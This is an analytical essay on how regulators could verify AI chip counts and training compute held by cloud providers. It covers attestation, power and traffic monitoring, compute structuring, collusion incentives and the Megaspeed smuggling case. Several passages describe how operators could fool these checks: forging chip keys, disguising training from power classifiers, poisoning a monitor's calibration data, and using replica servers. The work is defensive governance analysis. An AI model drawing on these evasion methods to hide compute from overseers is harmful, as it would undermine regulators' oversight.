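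Either plan would take 800 keys, because each chip signs with its own. If a specialist needed one day per chip, the job would take more than two years. Evidence from every chip is therefore harder to forge than a statement from one management machine on behalf of a whole cluster, which would take only one stolen key. A stolen certification key would be even worse, because the thief could certify any number of fake chips.

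Researchers have proposed several ways to make a copied key less useful. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel identify a GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A regulator would still need to know whether the method works across many thousands of chips and whether an operator could imitate a fingerprint.

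Another option is a sealed enclosure that shows signs of tampering or erases the key when someone opens it. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on such protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need heavy cooling. An enclosure could also hinder repairs, and even rare false alarms would be disruptive in a cluster of thousands of chips. If inspectors visit, though, the enclosure only has to show that someone opened it.

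The direct route protects against withholding better than the provider route does, but it doesn't prevent forgery, because the provider houses the chips either way. The provider route could offer most of the same protection against withholding if the provider had to forward unchanged reports in reply to the regulator's nonces and the regulator compared them with an outside registry. It remains weak if the regulator accepts the provider's own list or summary.

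### Checks that don't rely on the chip

An inspector can count chips without trusting any key, but BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that operators can pass an audit with non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. An inspector should therefore choose some servers at random, connect to them directly and ask their chips to sign a nonce. Replicas would fail this test because they have no valid key, and an operator who had copied a key would still need working GPUs in the racks. The visit should also be unannounced, as Rehman notes nuclear inspections are.

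Electricity records are another way to estimate a site's size. NVIDIA rates an eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. At full load, 1,500 GPUs in 188 servers would draw about 1.9 megawatts before cooling, and 700 GPUs in 88 servers would draw about 0.9 megawatts. The 1-megawatt difference would be obvious on a small neocloud's electricity bill, but at a 100-megawatt site it would be only 1% of the total and could be mistaken for an error in the estimate. The meter should belong to the utility, and a site with its own generators would need a separate meter for them.

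Power use may also help show what the chips are doing. Gloria Z notes that training and inference have distinct patterns of power draw and network traffic, though she is unsure how much detail such signals can give. An operator could try to disguise the pattern by adding irrelevant work, but it would have to keep the power records, the network traffic and the chips' own reports consistent with each other.

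Network taps would allow a more detailed check. A tap copies the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers. Combined with recomputation, which means running a job again to see whether it gives the declared result, it could work roughly as follows:

1. The provider declares each job, for example that a certain model received a certain input and produced a certain output. It sends the verifier only hashes of these, so the contents stay private.
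2. The tap hashes the traffic as it passes and sends those hashes to the verifier. The traffic itself stays in the building.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The provider loads the matching data into a secure test system on the site, which confirms that the data fit the earlier hashes.
5. The test system runs the job again and compares the result with the recorded output.

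The provider commits to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, so it can't prepare a clean sample. If a fraction *f* of the records would fail, the chance that the verifier misses them all after checking *k* records is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Traffic that doesn't match any declared job would itself be suspicious.

The tap's hashes don't depend on a key inside the AI chip. The second run may still depend on one, because the version Gloria Z describes takes place inside a confidential virtual machine. Using a separate test computer that both sides had inspected would avoid this, at extra cost.

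Inspectors have to check that no cable bypasses the taps and that nobody has tampered with them. A hidden training run could stay inside the monitored group of servers and send very little traffic outside it until someone removed the finished model. Large AI jobs don't always give exactly the same output when rerun, so the verifier has to allow small differences, which a cheating provider might exploit. According to Gloria Z, researchers have tried related methods with a small model inside a CPU's protected area but still need to test them on frontier models and in working data centers.

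Taps would be excessive for the TPP threshold, because the regulator mainly needs to know how many chips the customer can use. Taps make more sense for an agreement that limits what companies may train.

### A test with a provider that tries to cheat

A regulator could test these defences by paying a skilled team to act as a dishonest provider with full control of the building, servers and network.

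For example, a cloud company could divide 12,000 chips into 120 groups of 100. In each of 60 randomly chosen groups, a team would try to hide five chips for a month. The other 60 groups would run normally, with their usual faults and maintenance. One set of verifiers would judge each group from the provider's summary, a second from signed reports that the provider forwarded, and a third from direct challenges. None of the verifiers would know which groups were which.

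If one method caught the cheating in all 60 groups, its true detection rate would probably be above 95%, since a method that caught exactly 95% would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 60. The honest groups would show how often the method raised false alarms, which matters because verifiers could catch every cheat by accusing everyone.

Comparing forwarded reports with direct challenges would help most in choosing a route. Both should use the same registry, nonces and deadlines. If they performed equally well, as expected from the cryptography, the regulator could let providers forward the evidence and spend its money on the registry and inspections. If direct challenges did clearly better, the regulator would have a reason to build its own system. Repeating the test with the provider's own list of chips would show how much the result depended on the registry.

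To test separately for forgery, an independent laboratory could try to recover the signing keys from current AI chips on a fixed budget, then hand the machines to inspectors who would look for damage. This would give an estimate of the cost per chip and the chance of getting caught. If recovering a key cost $100 and left no visible damage, signatures would offer little protection against a determined provider. Hiding hundreds of chips would rarely be worth the money if each key cost $100,000 to recover, which is several times the price of an H100.

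## What chips cannot report without the provider

If the chip registry were complete and no keys were forged, a regulator would know which chips exist, roughly where they are and which of them answered today's challenge. But most rules on AI compute apply to companies, and a chip has no record of which company is using it. The regulator has to get that information from whoever rents out the chip.

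### Where each fact is kept

| Fact | Who holds it | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's model and identifier | The chip, which signs them | The chipmaker's certificates |
| Customer's account and payments | The provider | The customer's invoices and bank records |
| Customer's ultimate owner | The provider, using documents from the customer | Company registers |
| Which chips the customer had, and when | The provider's scheduler | Signed reports from those chips |
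| Which chips worked on the same job | The provider's scheduler, or the customer if it schedules its own jobs | Network traffic between the chips |
| Operations performed | The chip's counters, unsigned today | Chip-hours and electricity use |
| Purpose of the job | The customer | The customer's code and data |

Heim and colleagues found that customers can fake much of the information that identifies them, such as names, billing addresses and IP addresses, but can hardly alter the provider's record of what hardware they rented and for how long. Billing records are therefore better evidence of how much compute an account used than of who was behind it.

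The provider may not know which chips worked together, either. If it runs the training service, its scheduler places each job on particular machines, so it knows. But if a customer rents 100 bare servers, the customer decides whether they run one job or 20. *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (2025) describes the same divide. Customers know how their jobs work, but only the provider can see the network's layout and load. The paper proposes that customers and providers share information to make jobs run faster.

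A regulator could not bypass the provider by requiring large customers to register and declare the chips they rent. Honest customers would comply, but a company hiding a training run would not. The regulator would see chips running with no declared user and would have to ask the provider who was renting them.

If chips signed records of their own usage and connections, as O'Gara and colleagues envisage, some of these facts would come from the hardware. A chip could also store a customer's public key and include it in every signed report. But a key is only a number, so somebody would still have to establish which company controls it and who owns that company.

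### How the link to a customer breaks

The link between a chip and a customer is simplest when one company rents a whole server for a year, but many rentals are more complicated.

The hypervisor assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, and the provider can later reassign it to another customer's machine without changing the GPU's identifier. A dishonest operator could do more than reassign GPUs. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warns that resourceful adversaries can modify or virtualize GPUs, and that current models expose little telemetry that an outsider can trust.

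Several customers can also share one chip. NVIDIA lets operators divide an H100 into as many as seven isolated parts, so a single identifier may correspond to seven accounts at once. A rule based on chip counts would then need a way to count fractions of a chip.

Short rentals cause a similar problem over time. If a provider rents a GPU by the hour, up to 24 customers could use it in a day, and a daily challenge would fall within only one of their rentals. With 2,000 GPUs, the provider could log up to 48,000 rentals a day. The regulator wouldn't need a chip signature for each rental, but it would need the log to determine who had each chip between signatures.

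Even during a long rental, the chips can change. At the fault rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training run, 600 H100s would have four or five faults a month in the GPUs or their memory. If the provider replaces a faulty GPU, the new one has a different identifier, so a list of identifiers from the start of the rental is out of date.

Resale is harder to handle because the chip's owner may have no account for the final user. A data-center company might rent servers to a neocloud, which rents them to a reseller in Singapore, which rents them to a startup. Each company bills only the next one. The data-center company could truthfully report the neocloud as its customer, and the regulator would learn nothing about the startup.

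The startup may know equally little about the chips. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a cloud customer gets a model name, a region and a price, and the provider or reseller could misstate what it is supplying. So the identifiers and the purpose are known to companies at opposite ends of the chain, and no document connects the two unless the law requires one.

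US law has only recently begun to require parts of that document. In June 2026, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they learned with the government. Under its November rule, BIS now expects data centers to investigate who owns their customers. The Remote Access Security Act could go further. If BIS used the powers in the act, providers would have to check that both buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In the example, only the check on end users would reach the startup.

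Resale also limits Egan and Heim's argument that renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them. A cloud provider can keep checking who uses a chip only if it knows about every reseller between itself and the user.

### Binding chips to a rental

The provider could connect the two kinds of evidence with a signed rental record. It would work roughly like this:

1. At the start of a rental, the verifier sends nonces, and the provider collects a signed report from each chip.
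2. The provider writes a record with the account number, the customer's company registration number, the start time and the chips' identifiers. It adds a hash of the chip reports.
3. The provider signs the record and the customer countersigns it.
4. The provider sends a hash of the record to the verifier straight away, so that nobody can backdate it later.
5. If a chip is replaced, the rental changes or the rental ends, both companies sign an update that includes the previous record's hash.

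When the customer uses confidential computing, the processor itself could sign evidence that refers to the particular rental. Intel's signed report on a confidential virtual machine has a 64-byte field that software inside the machine can fill in, and the customer's software could put the hash of the countersigned rental record there.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system that combines evidence from a chipmaker and a cloud provider. It was built for a different problem, in which an operator runs a confidential virtual machine on hardware it can physically attack and falsely claims the machine is in a reputable data center. The system combines the Intel processor's report with one from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records how a computer started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, so the TPM's signature indicates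 whose data center the computer is in.

Both reports contain some of the same start-up measurements, so a verifier can check that these match. A dishonest operator could forward the TPM request to a genuine Google server while running the virtual machine elsewhere. To prevent this, the system ties the TPM's signing key to the software that started the host, and the virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its own report. Rezabek and colleagues ran this version on Google Cloud servers that a customer rents whole.

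The protection is weaker for ordinary virtual machines, where the provider runs a software version of the TPM and issues its certificate, so the result depends on the provider's integrity. Rezabek and colleagues consider relying on the provider reasonable because a cloud company would lose more from being caught cheating than it could gain. A customer might accept this argument, but a regulator checking the provider is trying to find out whether it is true. The system also links a virtual machine to a server and a provider but not to a customer's account, so the rental record would have to supply that link.

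A customer could check for itself whether the provider had switched chips. The topology-certificate method measures tiny differences in how quickly each part of a GPU reaches its memory, which form a pattern specific to that chip. A changed pattern would suggest that the job had moved to another chip, though it wouldn't identify the new one. On one RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. A regulator would want results from many data-center GPUs over months before relying on this method.

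Even a perfect rental record shows only that two companies agreed on who had which chips. It doesn't show who owns the customer, because the registration number may belong to a shell company, or whether the customer passed its access on to somebody else. If every reseller had to sign a similar record with the same chip identifiers, the regulator could follow the chain, but only as far as the first reseller that refused or lied.

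The record also doesn't show what the chips did. If the provider and the customer both want to hide a rental, they can sign a false record or none.

### What a provider can infer from power and traffic

A provider can learn something about a job without opening the customer's files. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that could tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but cautioned that a 5% error rate might be far too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator. Researchers have since improved on these classifiers and tested what happens when a customer tries to disguise a job.

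Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to detect whether a GPU was training a model. It used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of GPU, and the classifier was right 98.2% of the time.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier. When they spread disguised training over several GPUs in one server, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of cases, even with disguises it had not been trained on. It did worst on single-GPU jobs designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of it, catching 43–87% of those with new disguises. The multi-GPU result is encouraging for large training runs, which have to use many GPUs, although the largest servers tested had eight.

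The classifier also flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, a provider that checked 1,000 permitted jobs would get about 30 false alarms. The provider could ask those customers for an explanation, but it couldn't responsibly report all of them as violators.

Rahman and Tajdari's results fit the provider route well in one respect, because a customer who rents a GPU usually can't tamper with the provider's host software. But a provider reporting on itself can invent the readings, and they say the chip would need to protect and sign its counters in that case.

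An outside power sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it hadn't seen. Much of the difference came from the weight update in each training step, which doesn't happen during inference. Disguising the update slowed training by 28–69%. But installing a probe on every GPU in a large data center would be a big job.

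A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. In large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93–267% more compute.

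The power traces came from a simulation, so a real building with cooling, batteries and many customers might give worse results. The meter detects a regular rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues note that other work with a similar cycle can set it off. Even when the meter correctly detects training, it doesn't show the purpose. For example, companies also train commercial recommender systems, which the US rule exempts. To tell an exempt job from a covered one, a regulator would probably need the customer's declaration and some way to inspect the model.

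Network traffic can help identify which chips are working together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for diagnosing slow training jobs, developed with Huawei Cloud. The cloud's engineers knew which machines each customer had rented but not which machines were working together. The system puts two GPUs in the same group if a minute of traffic records shows them exchanging data. It then merges groups that use the same set of servers, since traffic between GPUs inside one server never reaches the network switches.

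Jiang and colleagues report that this identified jobs with 100% accuracy on Huawei's platform, where one example cluster had 2,880 GPUs. But the customers had no reason to hide their jobs. Someone who wanted to hide theirs could send dummy traffic between unrelated jobs to make them look like one, or use methods that communicate less often.

Confidential computing, which hides the customer's data from the host, also reduces what the provider can measure. The software that reads the GPU's counters runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the provider would depend on the customer for most of the nine readings in Rahman and Tajdari's test.

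The provider would still have its billing records, its network records and measurements of the power drawn at the cable. The Huawei method needs only the addresses, sizes and times of messages, which stay visible when the contents are encrypted. So a provider could probably still group chips into jobs and recognize many training runs.

### 700 chips at each of two providers

A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of two unconnected providers. Even if both providers have complete records and report honestly, each would see 11,082,400 TPP, just under the US threshold of 12,000,000, while the customer would have 22,164,800 in total.

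The customer may not be breaking the US rule, which counts compute at one data center or a group of linked ones. But it could break a rule about the total compute used to train a model, such as the EU's, which has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the 1,400 chips would reach that threshold in about seven months. By then, each provider would have seen about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold.

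Reports sent directly from the chips wouldn't reveal the total either. The regulator would receive 1,400 valid signatures from two sites, mixed with those of every other customer. Only someone who receives both providers' customer records can add the two halves. The regulator needs evidence from the chips to confirm the hardware, and records from more than one provider to identify the customer using it.

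Splitting a job to stay under a limit is called compute structuring, after the practice of dividing bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using an identifier in place of the customer's name. Reporting would start well below the legal limit; for a limit of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest looking at jobs of 10²⁴ or more. Each half of the split job in the example would pass 10²⁴ in about six weeks.

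The central body would then look for jobs that belong together. It would add up a customer's jobs that ran one after another, since a developer could train for a month at one provider and take the half-finished model to the next. It would also add up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total was over the limit, somebody would investigate.

The method works only if both providers use the same identifier for the customer. If one contract is with a subsidiary in Singapore and the other with one in Ireland, each provider has to trace its customer to the same parent company. Otherwise, the central body will treat the subsidiaries as unrelated. It might still notice the data passing between them, which would be a reason to look more closely at who owns them.

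Newer training methods reduce that traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on computers that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. At 38-minute intervals, each site would send about 7.6 terabytes a day. A provider could easily measure that much traffic, but might also see it from a customer moving video or backups.

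Seferis and Fist think such exchanges would still stand out, because an ordinary training run sends little to the outside world. They accept that their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can support the most advanced training. That assumption is weaker if customers can split jobs, because a neocloud too small to host a whole run may be able to host a tenth of it. Their case rests on analysis, so the method still needs to be tested on real providers' records.

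### A trial of the joined records

The cheating test in the previous section would show whether a regulator can find hidden chips. A separate trial should test whether the regulator can match known chips to the right customers.

For example, two competing cloud companies and a reseller could each provide their normal records and chip reports for a month. The organizers would set up 300 test rentals and keep the correct answers secret. Some customers would rent by the hour, some would share a GPU, some would come through the reseller, and some would have a chip replaced partway through. A verifier would then identify which company had which chips each hour. If it got all 300 rentals right, its true error rate on rentals like these would probably be below 1%.

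Another 60 customers would split their chips between the two clouds under different subsidiaries' names. The organizers would also include unrelated companies with similar names, because a verifier could find every split customer by merging too many accounts. The providers would deliberately enter the wrong account or end time for another group of rentals. Comparing records with and without the customer's countersignature would show how many of these errors the countersignature caught.

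The trial should also include training jobs that the organizers know about, both plain and disguised. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, shows why. Kimpson monitored one GPU with software that learned from recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything different. With good recordings, the software caught all 188 hidden training sessions. Another version left some permitted work out of the recordings that defined normal activity but included it in those that set the alarm level. That version missed all 188 sessions, but it raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working well.

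Running ordinary training exposed the fault, since the good monitor flagged all of it and the faulty one flagged only 0.17%. But Kimpson also found that an operator could slip a little training into the recordings used to set the alarm level. The monitor then still recognized ordinary training but missed a disguised run, so it would have passed a trial that used only ordinary training. The organizers should repeat the whole trial with confidential computing switched on, when the provider has the fewest readings.

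## Whether providers would misreport or collude with customers

How much a regulator should spend on checking providers depends on how often they would file false reports, which nobody has measured for compute. Indirect evidence comes from what a provider stands to gain, recent chip-smuggling cases, and other industries where governments rely on companies to report on their customers or to hire their own auditors.

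### Four ways a report can be false

| Cause | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A clerk enters the wrong end date for a rental | The customer's invoice |
| Wilful blindness | The provider never asks who owns a new customer that pays through a shell company | The provider's file on the customer, or the lack of one |
| Misreporting for the provider's own benefit | The provider leaves out chips that it bought from a smuggler | A chip registry or an inspection |
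| Collusion | The provider and the customer both record 700 chips when the customer has 1,500 | Evidence that neither company controls, such as the utility's meter |

Honest errors should overstate a customer's compute about as often as they understate it. If almost every error in a provider's filings understates compute, the regulator has reason to suspect that the provider is deliberately underreporting.

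Comparing the provider's records with the customer's will catch errors and many lies told by only one party, but it won't catch collusion, because the two sets of records will agree. In cases of wilful blindness, everything in the report may be true as far as the provider knows, so the regulator would have to show that the provider had reason to ask a question and chose not to.

### When a false report pays

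A simple model compares the profit from lying with the expected fine. Suppose a false report lets a provider keep a contract worth *V*, on which it earns a profit margin *m*. If the regulator catches and fines the provider with probability *p*, and the fine is twice the contract's value, lying pays on average when:

*mV* > *p* × 2*V*, or *p* < *m*/2

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum ($374,474 after the 2025 inflation adjustment), whichever is greater. BIS sometimes imposes the maximum. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, roughly twice the value of its unlicensed exports to China.

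A provider that rents 1,500 H100s to a Chinese-owned customer without a licence, at $2 per chip-hour, collects about $26.3 million a year. With a 30% margin, it earns $7.9 million. The maximum fine is $52.6 million, so lying is profitable only if the chance of that fine is below 15%. The expected fine is $5.3 million if BIS catches one such provider in ten and $10.5 million if it catches one in five.

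This calculation treats the rental as the transaction. BIS might count the value of the chips instead, which would be $45 million at $30,000 each. The maximum fine would then be $90 million, and the break-even chance would fall to about 9%.

The value of *m* depends on what else the provider could do with the chips. A provider with a waiting list could rent them to somebody else, so it gains only the extra that the forbidden customer will pay. If that is 5% of the contract, the break-even chance of a fine is 2.5%. A provider with empty racks has already paid for its chips, so any rent above the cost of power and staff is a gain. If that is 70%, lying pays unless the chance of a fine is above 35%. A slump in demand for AI chips would therefore make false reports more attractive.

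Attestation can greatly raise the chance of detection. In the earlier example, 800 of the 1,500 chips were hidden, and five random challenges from a complete registry had a 98% chance of finding at least one. But detection doesn't always lead to a fine. If BIS fines one in three of the providers it catches, the overall chance of a fine is about 33%. That is enough to deter the provider with a 30% margin, but not quite enough to deter the one with empty racks.

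Attestation also gives providers more reason to lie about who uses their chips than about how many chips they have. A provider that can't hide its chips can let all 1,500 produce reports and attribute 800 of them to a Dutch company that is a front for the same customer. Every signature would be valid, and the chance of detection would depend on how well somebody checked the Dutch company's ownership.

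Fines deter only companies that can pay them. If a shell company earns a 30% margin on a contract and its assets are worth only 25% of the contract, it gains more than it could lose, so lying is profitable even if BIS is certain to catch it. Deterring such companies requires the threat of prison or of losing the chips. The alternative is to refuse to sell them any.

### When the provider owns part of the customer

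Heim and colleagues were most worried about providers that are also AI developers or have close partnerships with them. They saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in these cases, because the provider and the developer both profit when AI development goes faster. Their examples in early 2024 were Google, which builds data centers for its own products, and the partnerships between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon.

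Those ties had grown by late 2025. After OpenAI restructured that October, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, a stake Microsoft valued at around $135 billion. OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and NVIDIA up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

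The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers in January 2024, covering Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff report, published a year later, found that the deals gave the cloud companies, to varying degrees, rights to a share of revenue, some say in the developer's decisions and access to sensitive technical information. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. Invoices between two such companies are therefore weaker evidence than invoices between unrelated companies, because part of the payment is money the provider invested.

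The simple model can fail when the provider owns a stake in the customer. Suppose a provider owns a quarter of a developer worth $500 billion, and a hidden training run would raise the developer's value by 1%. The provider's share of the gain is $1.25 billion. If the computing contract is worth $300 million, the maximum fine is twice that, $600 million, so lying would be profitable even if the provider expected BIS to fine it. This assumes that the gain would last after the lie was discovered, which it might not. Still, the contract's value is the wrong basis for a fine when the provider profits through its stake, and the provider's total revenue would be a better one.

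Developers have also spread their work among more providers. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This makes large-scale misreporting harder to organize, because several competing companies would each have to misreport their part. It doesn't constrain companies that train models in their own data centers, such as Google, which could misreport its use of its own chips without anyone else's agreement.

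The chipmaker has similar ties. NVIDIA owns shares in CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, and agreed in September 2025 to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. If NVIDIA verified CoreWeave's chips under the split route, it would be checking a company that it sells to and partly owns.

Heim and colleagues proposed several ways to deter misreporting and collusion. Spot checks, outside scrutiny, a chip registry and a whistleblower scheme would make detection more likely. They also suggested making operating licences, or access to the newest chips, depend on honest reporting, since losing either would be a far heavier penalty than any fine. Independence rules between providers and customers would reduce the gain from lying, as would using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. In the longer term, they thought providers might need prudential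 regulation, like the rules that decide whether a bank is fit to do business.

Independence rules would address the conflict most directly, but they would now require unwinding some of the largest investments in the industry. They also wouldn't work for Google, which is both the cloud provider and the customer. Paying whistleblowers would cost less, and collusion between large companies usually requires many employees to stay silent. A 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. In the case of the 1,500 H100s, an engineer who reported the provider could collect at least $5 million.

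### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is at the center of the largest recent chip-diversion case. It grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became NVIDIA's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025).

In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. Investigators asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents visited the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

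In November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell them anything subject to US export rules and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule but didn't say that any had occurred.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of NVIDIA chips after NVIDIA said it had cut the company off, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. When a chipmaker stops selling to a company, that company may still be able to buy the chips from resellers. Bloomberg had also reported a gap between the hardware Megaspeed imported and the capacity of the data centers it had disclosed.

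The most serious claims are still allegations. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced on December 8 that prosecutors had charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. They allege that he used his companies as a front to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. The other two defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the server maker Super Micro, and a Super Micro sales manager. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) values the servers in the wider case at about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 of them through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed.

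According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the scheme allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had been sent to China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the other two men are fugitives. A fourth man, charged in March, signed a plea agreement in September. Megaspeed isn't a defendant and has denied the accusations against it.

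In December 2025, NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that its staff had repeatedly visited Megaspeed's facilities and that "the GPUs are where they are supposed to be". That may have been true of every machine they saw, but visitors who count servers at the sites a company discloses learn nothing about servers delivered elsewhere.

### What NVIDIA knew

The December 2026 hearings were largely about wilful blindness by a chipmaker, not a cloud provider. On December 1, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". Two days later, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, observes that the first statement is about what Megaspeed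 did and the second only about what Huang believed, so a later finding of diversion wouldn't necessarily contradict the second.

In his written statement to the Senate, Huang cites Fleet Intelligence as one response to smuggling but concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at the hearing that smuggling was happening and maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls.

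Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". The committee's majority said Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed, or what due diligence the company had done on Megaspeed. Gioino also reports NVIDIA's defense that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, since the government had never sent it an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a sale to a particular customer needs a licence.

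The accusation isn't proven. A chief executive may not know what his compliance staff did, and the same committees questioned NVIDIA's general counsel separately. To its credit, NVIDIA stopped the sales without being formally ordered to, although only after investigators had asked for its records. But the dispute shows how hard it is to establish wilful blindness. After more than 11 hours of questions, lawmakers still couldn't tell what the company had checked. If a rule had required companies to record their due diligence on each large customer before the sale, lawmakers could have answered that question quickly.

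The case also exposes a weakness in ownership checks. Alice Huang, who isn't related to Jensen Huang, stepped down as Megaspeed's managing director in November 2023, but the joint government statement calls her the chief executive whom agents interviewed in June 2025. The indictment alleges that an unnamed executive, whose career matches hers, kept a leadership role after formally leaving. Alice Huang has not been charged. A provider that relied on a company register in 2024 could have been wrong about who was in charge.

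### From smuggling to false compute reports

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reach China. The first is purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The second is transshipment. Between 2023 and 2025, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The third is opaque ownership. Kondi's example is Megaspeed, whose imports reportedly came to $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

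The purchases and shipments that C4ADS documented total $15.1 million, or about 0.3% of Megaspeed's reported imports. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade, which seems right because they include only chips that the records name explicitly. But the documented total is so small by comparison that the case against neoclouds depends mostly on a few large investigations that no court has yet ruled on.

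Server makers can lose track of their products as well. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer had sent the machine to Malaysia. Gigabyte could have recorded the shipment honestly and still have the wrong country on file for the server.

These cases justify treating small and little-known cloud companies as possible opponents. If the allegations are true, people who wanted chips in China used a company that called itself a cloud provider, hid orders behind a front and deceived inspectors.

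The cases don't show how common this is among neoclouds, because investigators look where they already have suspicions. They also don't involve false compute reports, because neoclouds had no general duty to file any. Many neoclouds with Chinese customers were acting lawfully. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that renting chips to these customers was still legal in August 2026.

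The smuggling cases are even weaker evidence about hyperscalers. The routes that C4ADS traced run through small suppliers, trading companies and Megaspeed. A hyperscaler can serve a Chinese customer without shipping servers anywhere, so if it cheated, it would more likely do so in its customer records, and smuggling cases wouldn't reveal that.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Regulators elsewhere have tried to solve the same problem by requiring companies to hire auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

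In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected 233 plants for a system in which the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors.

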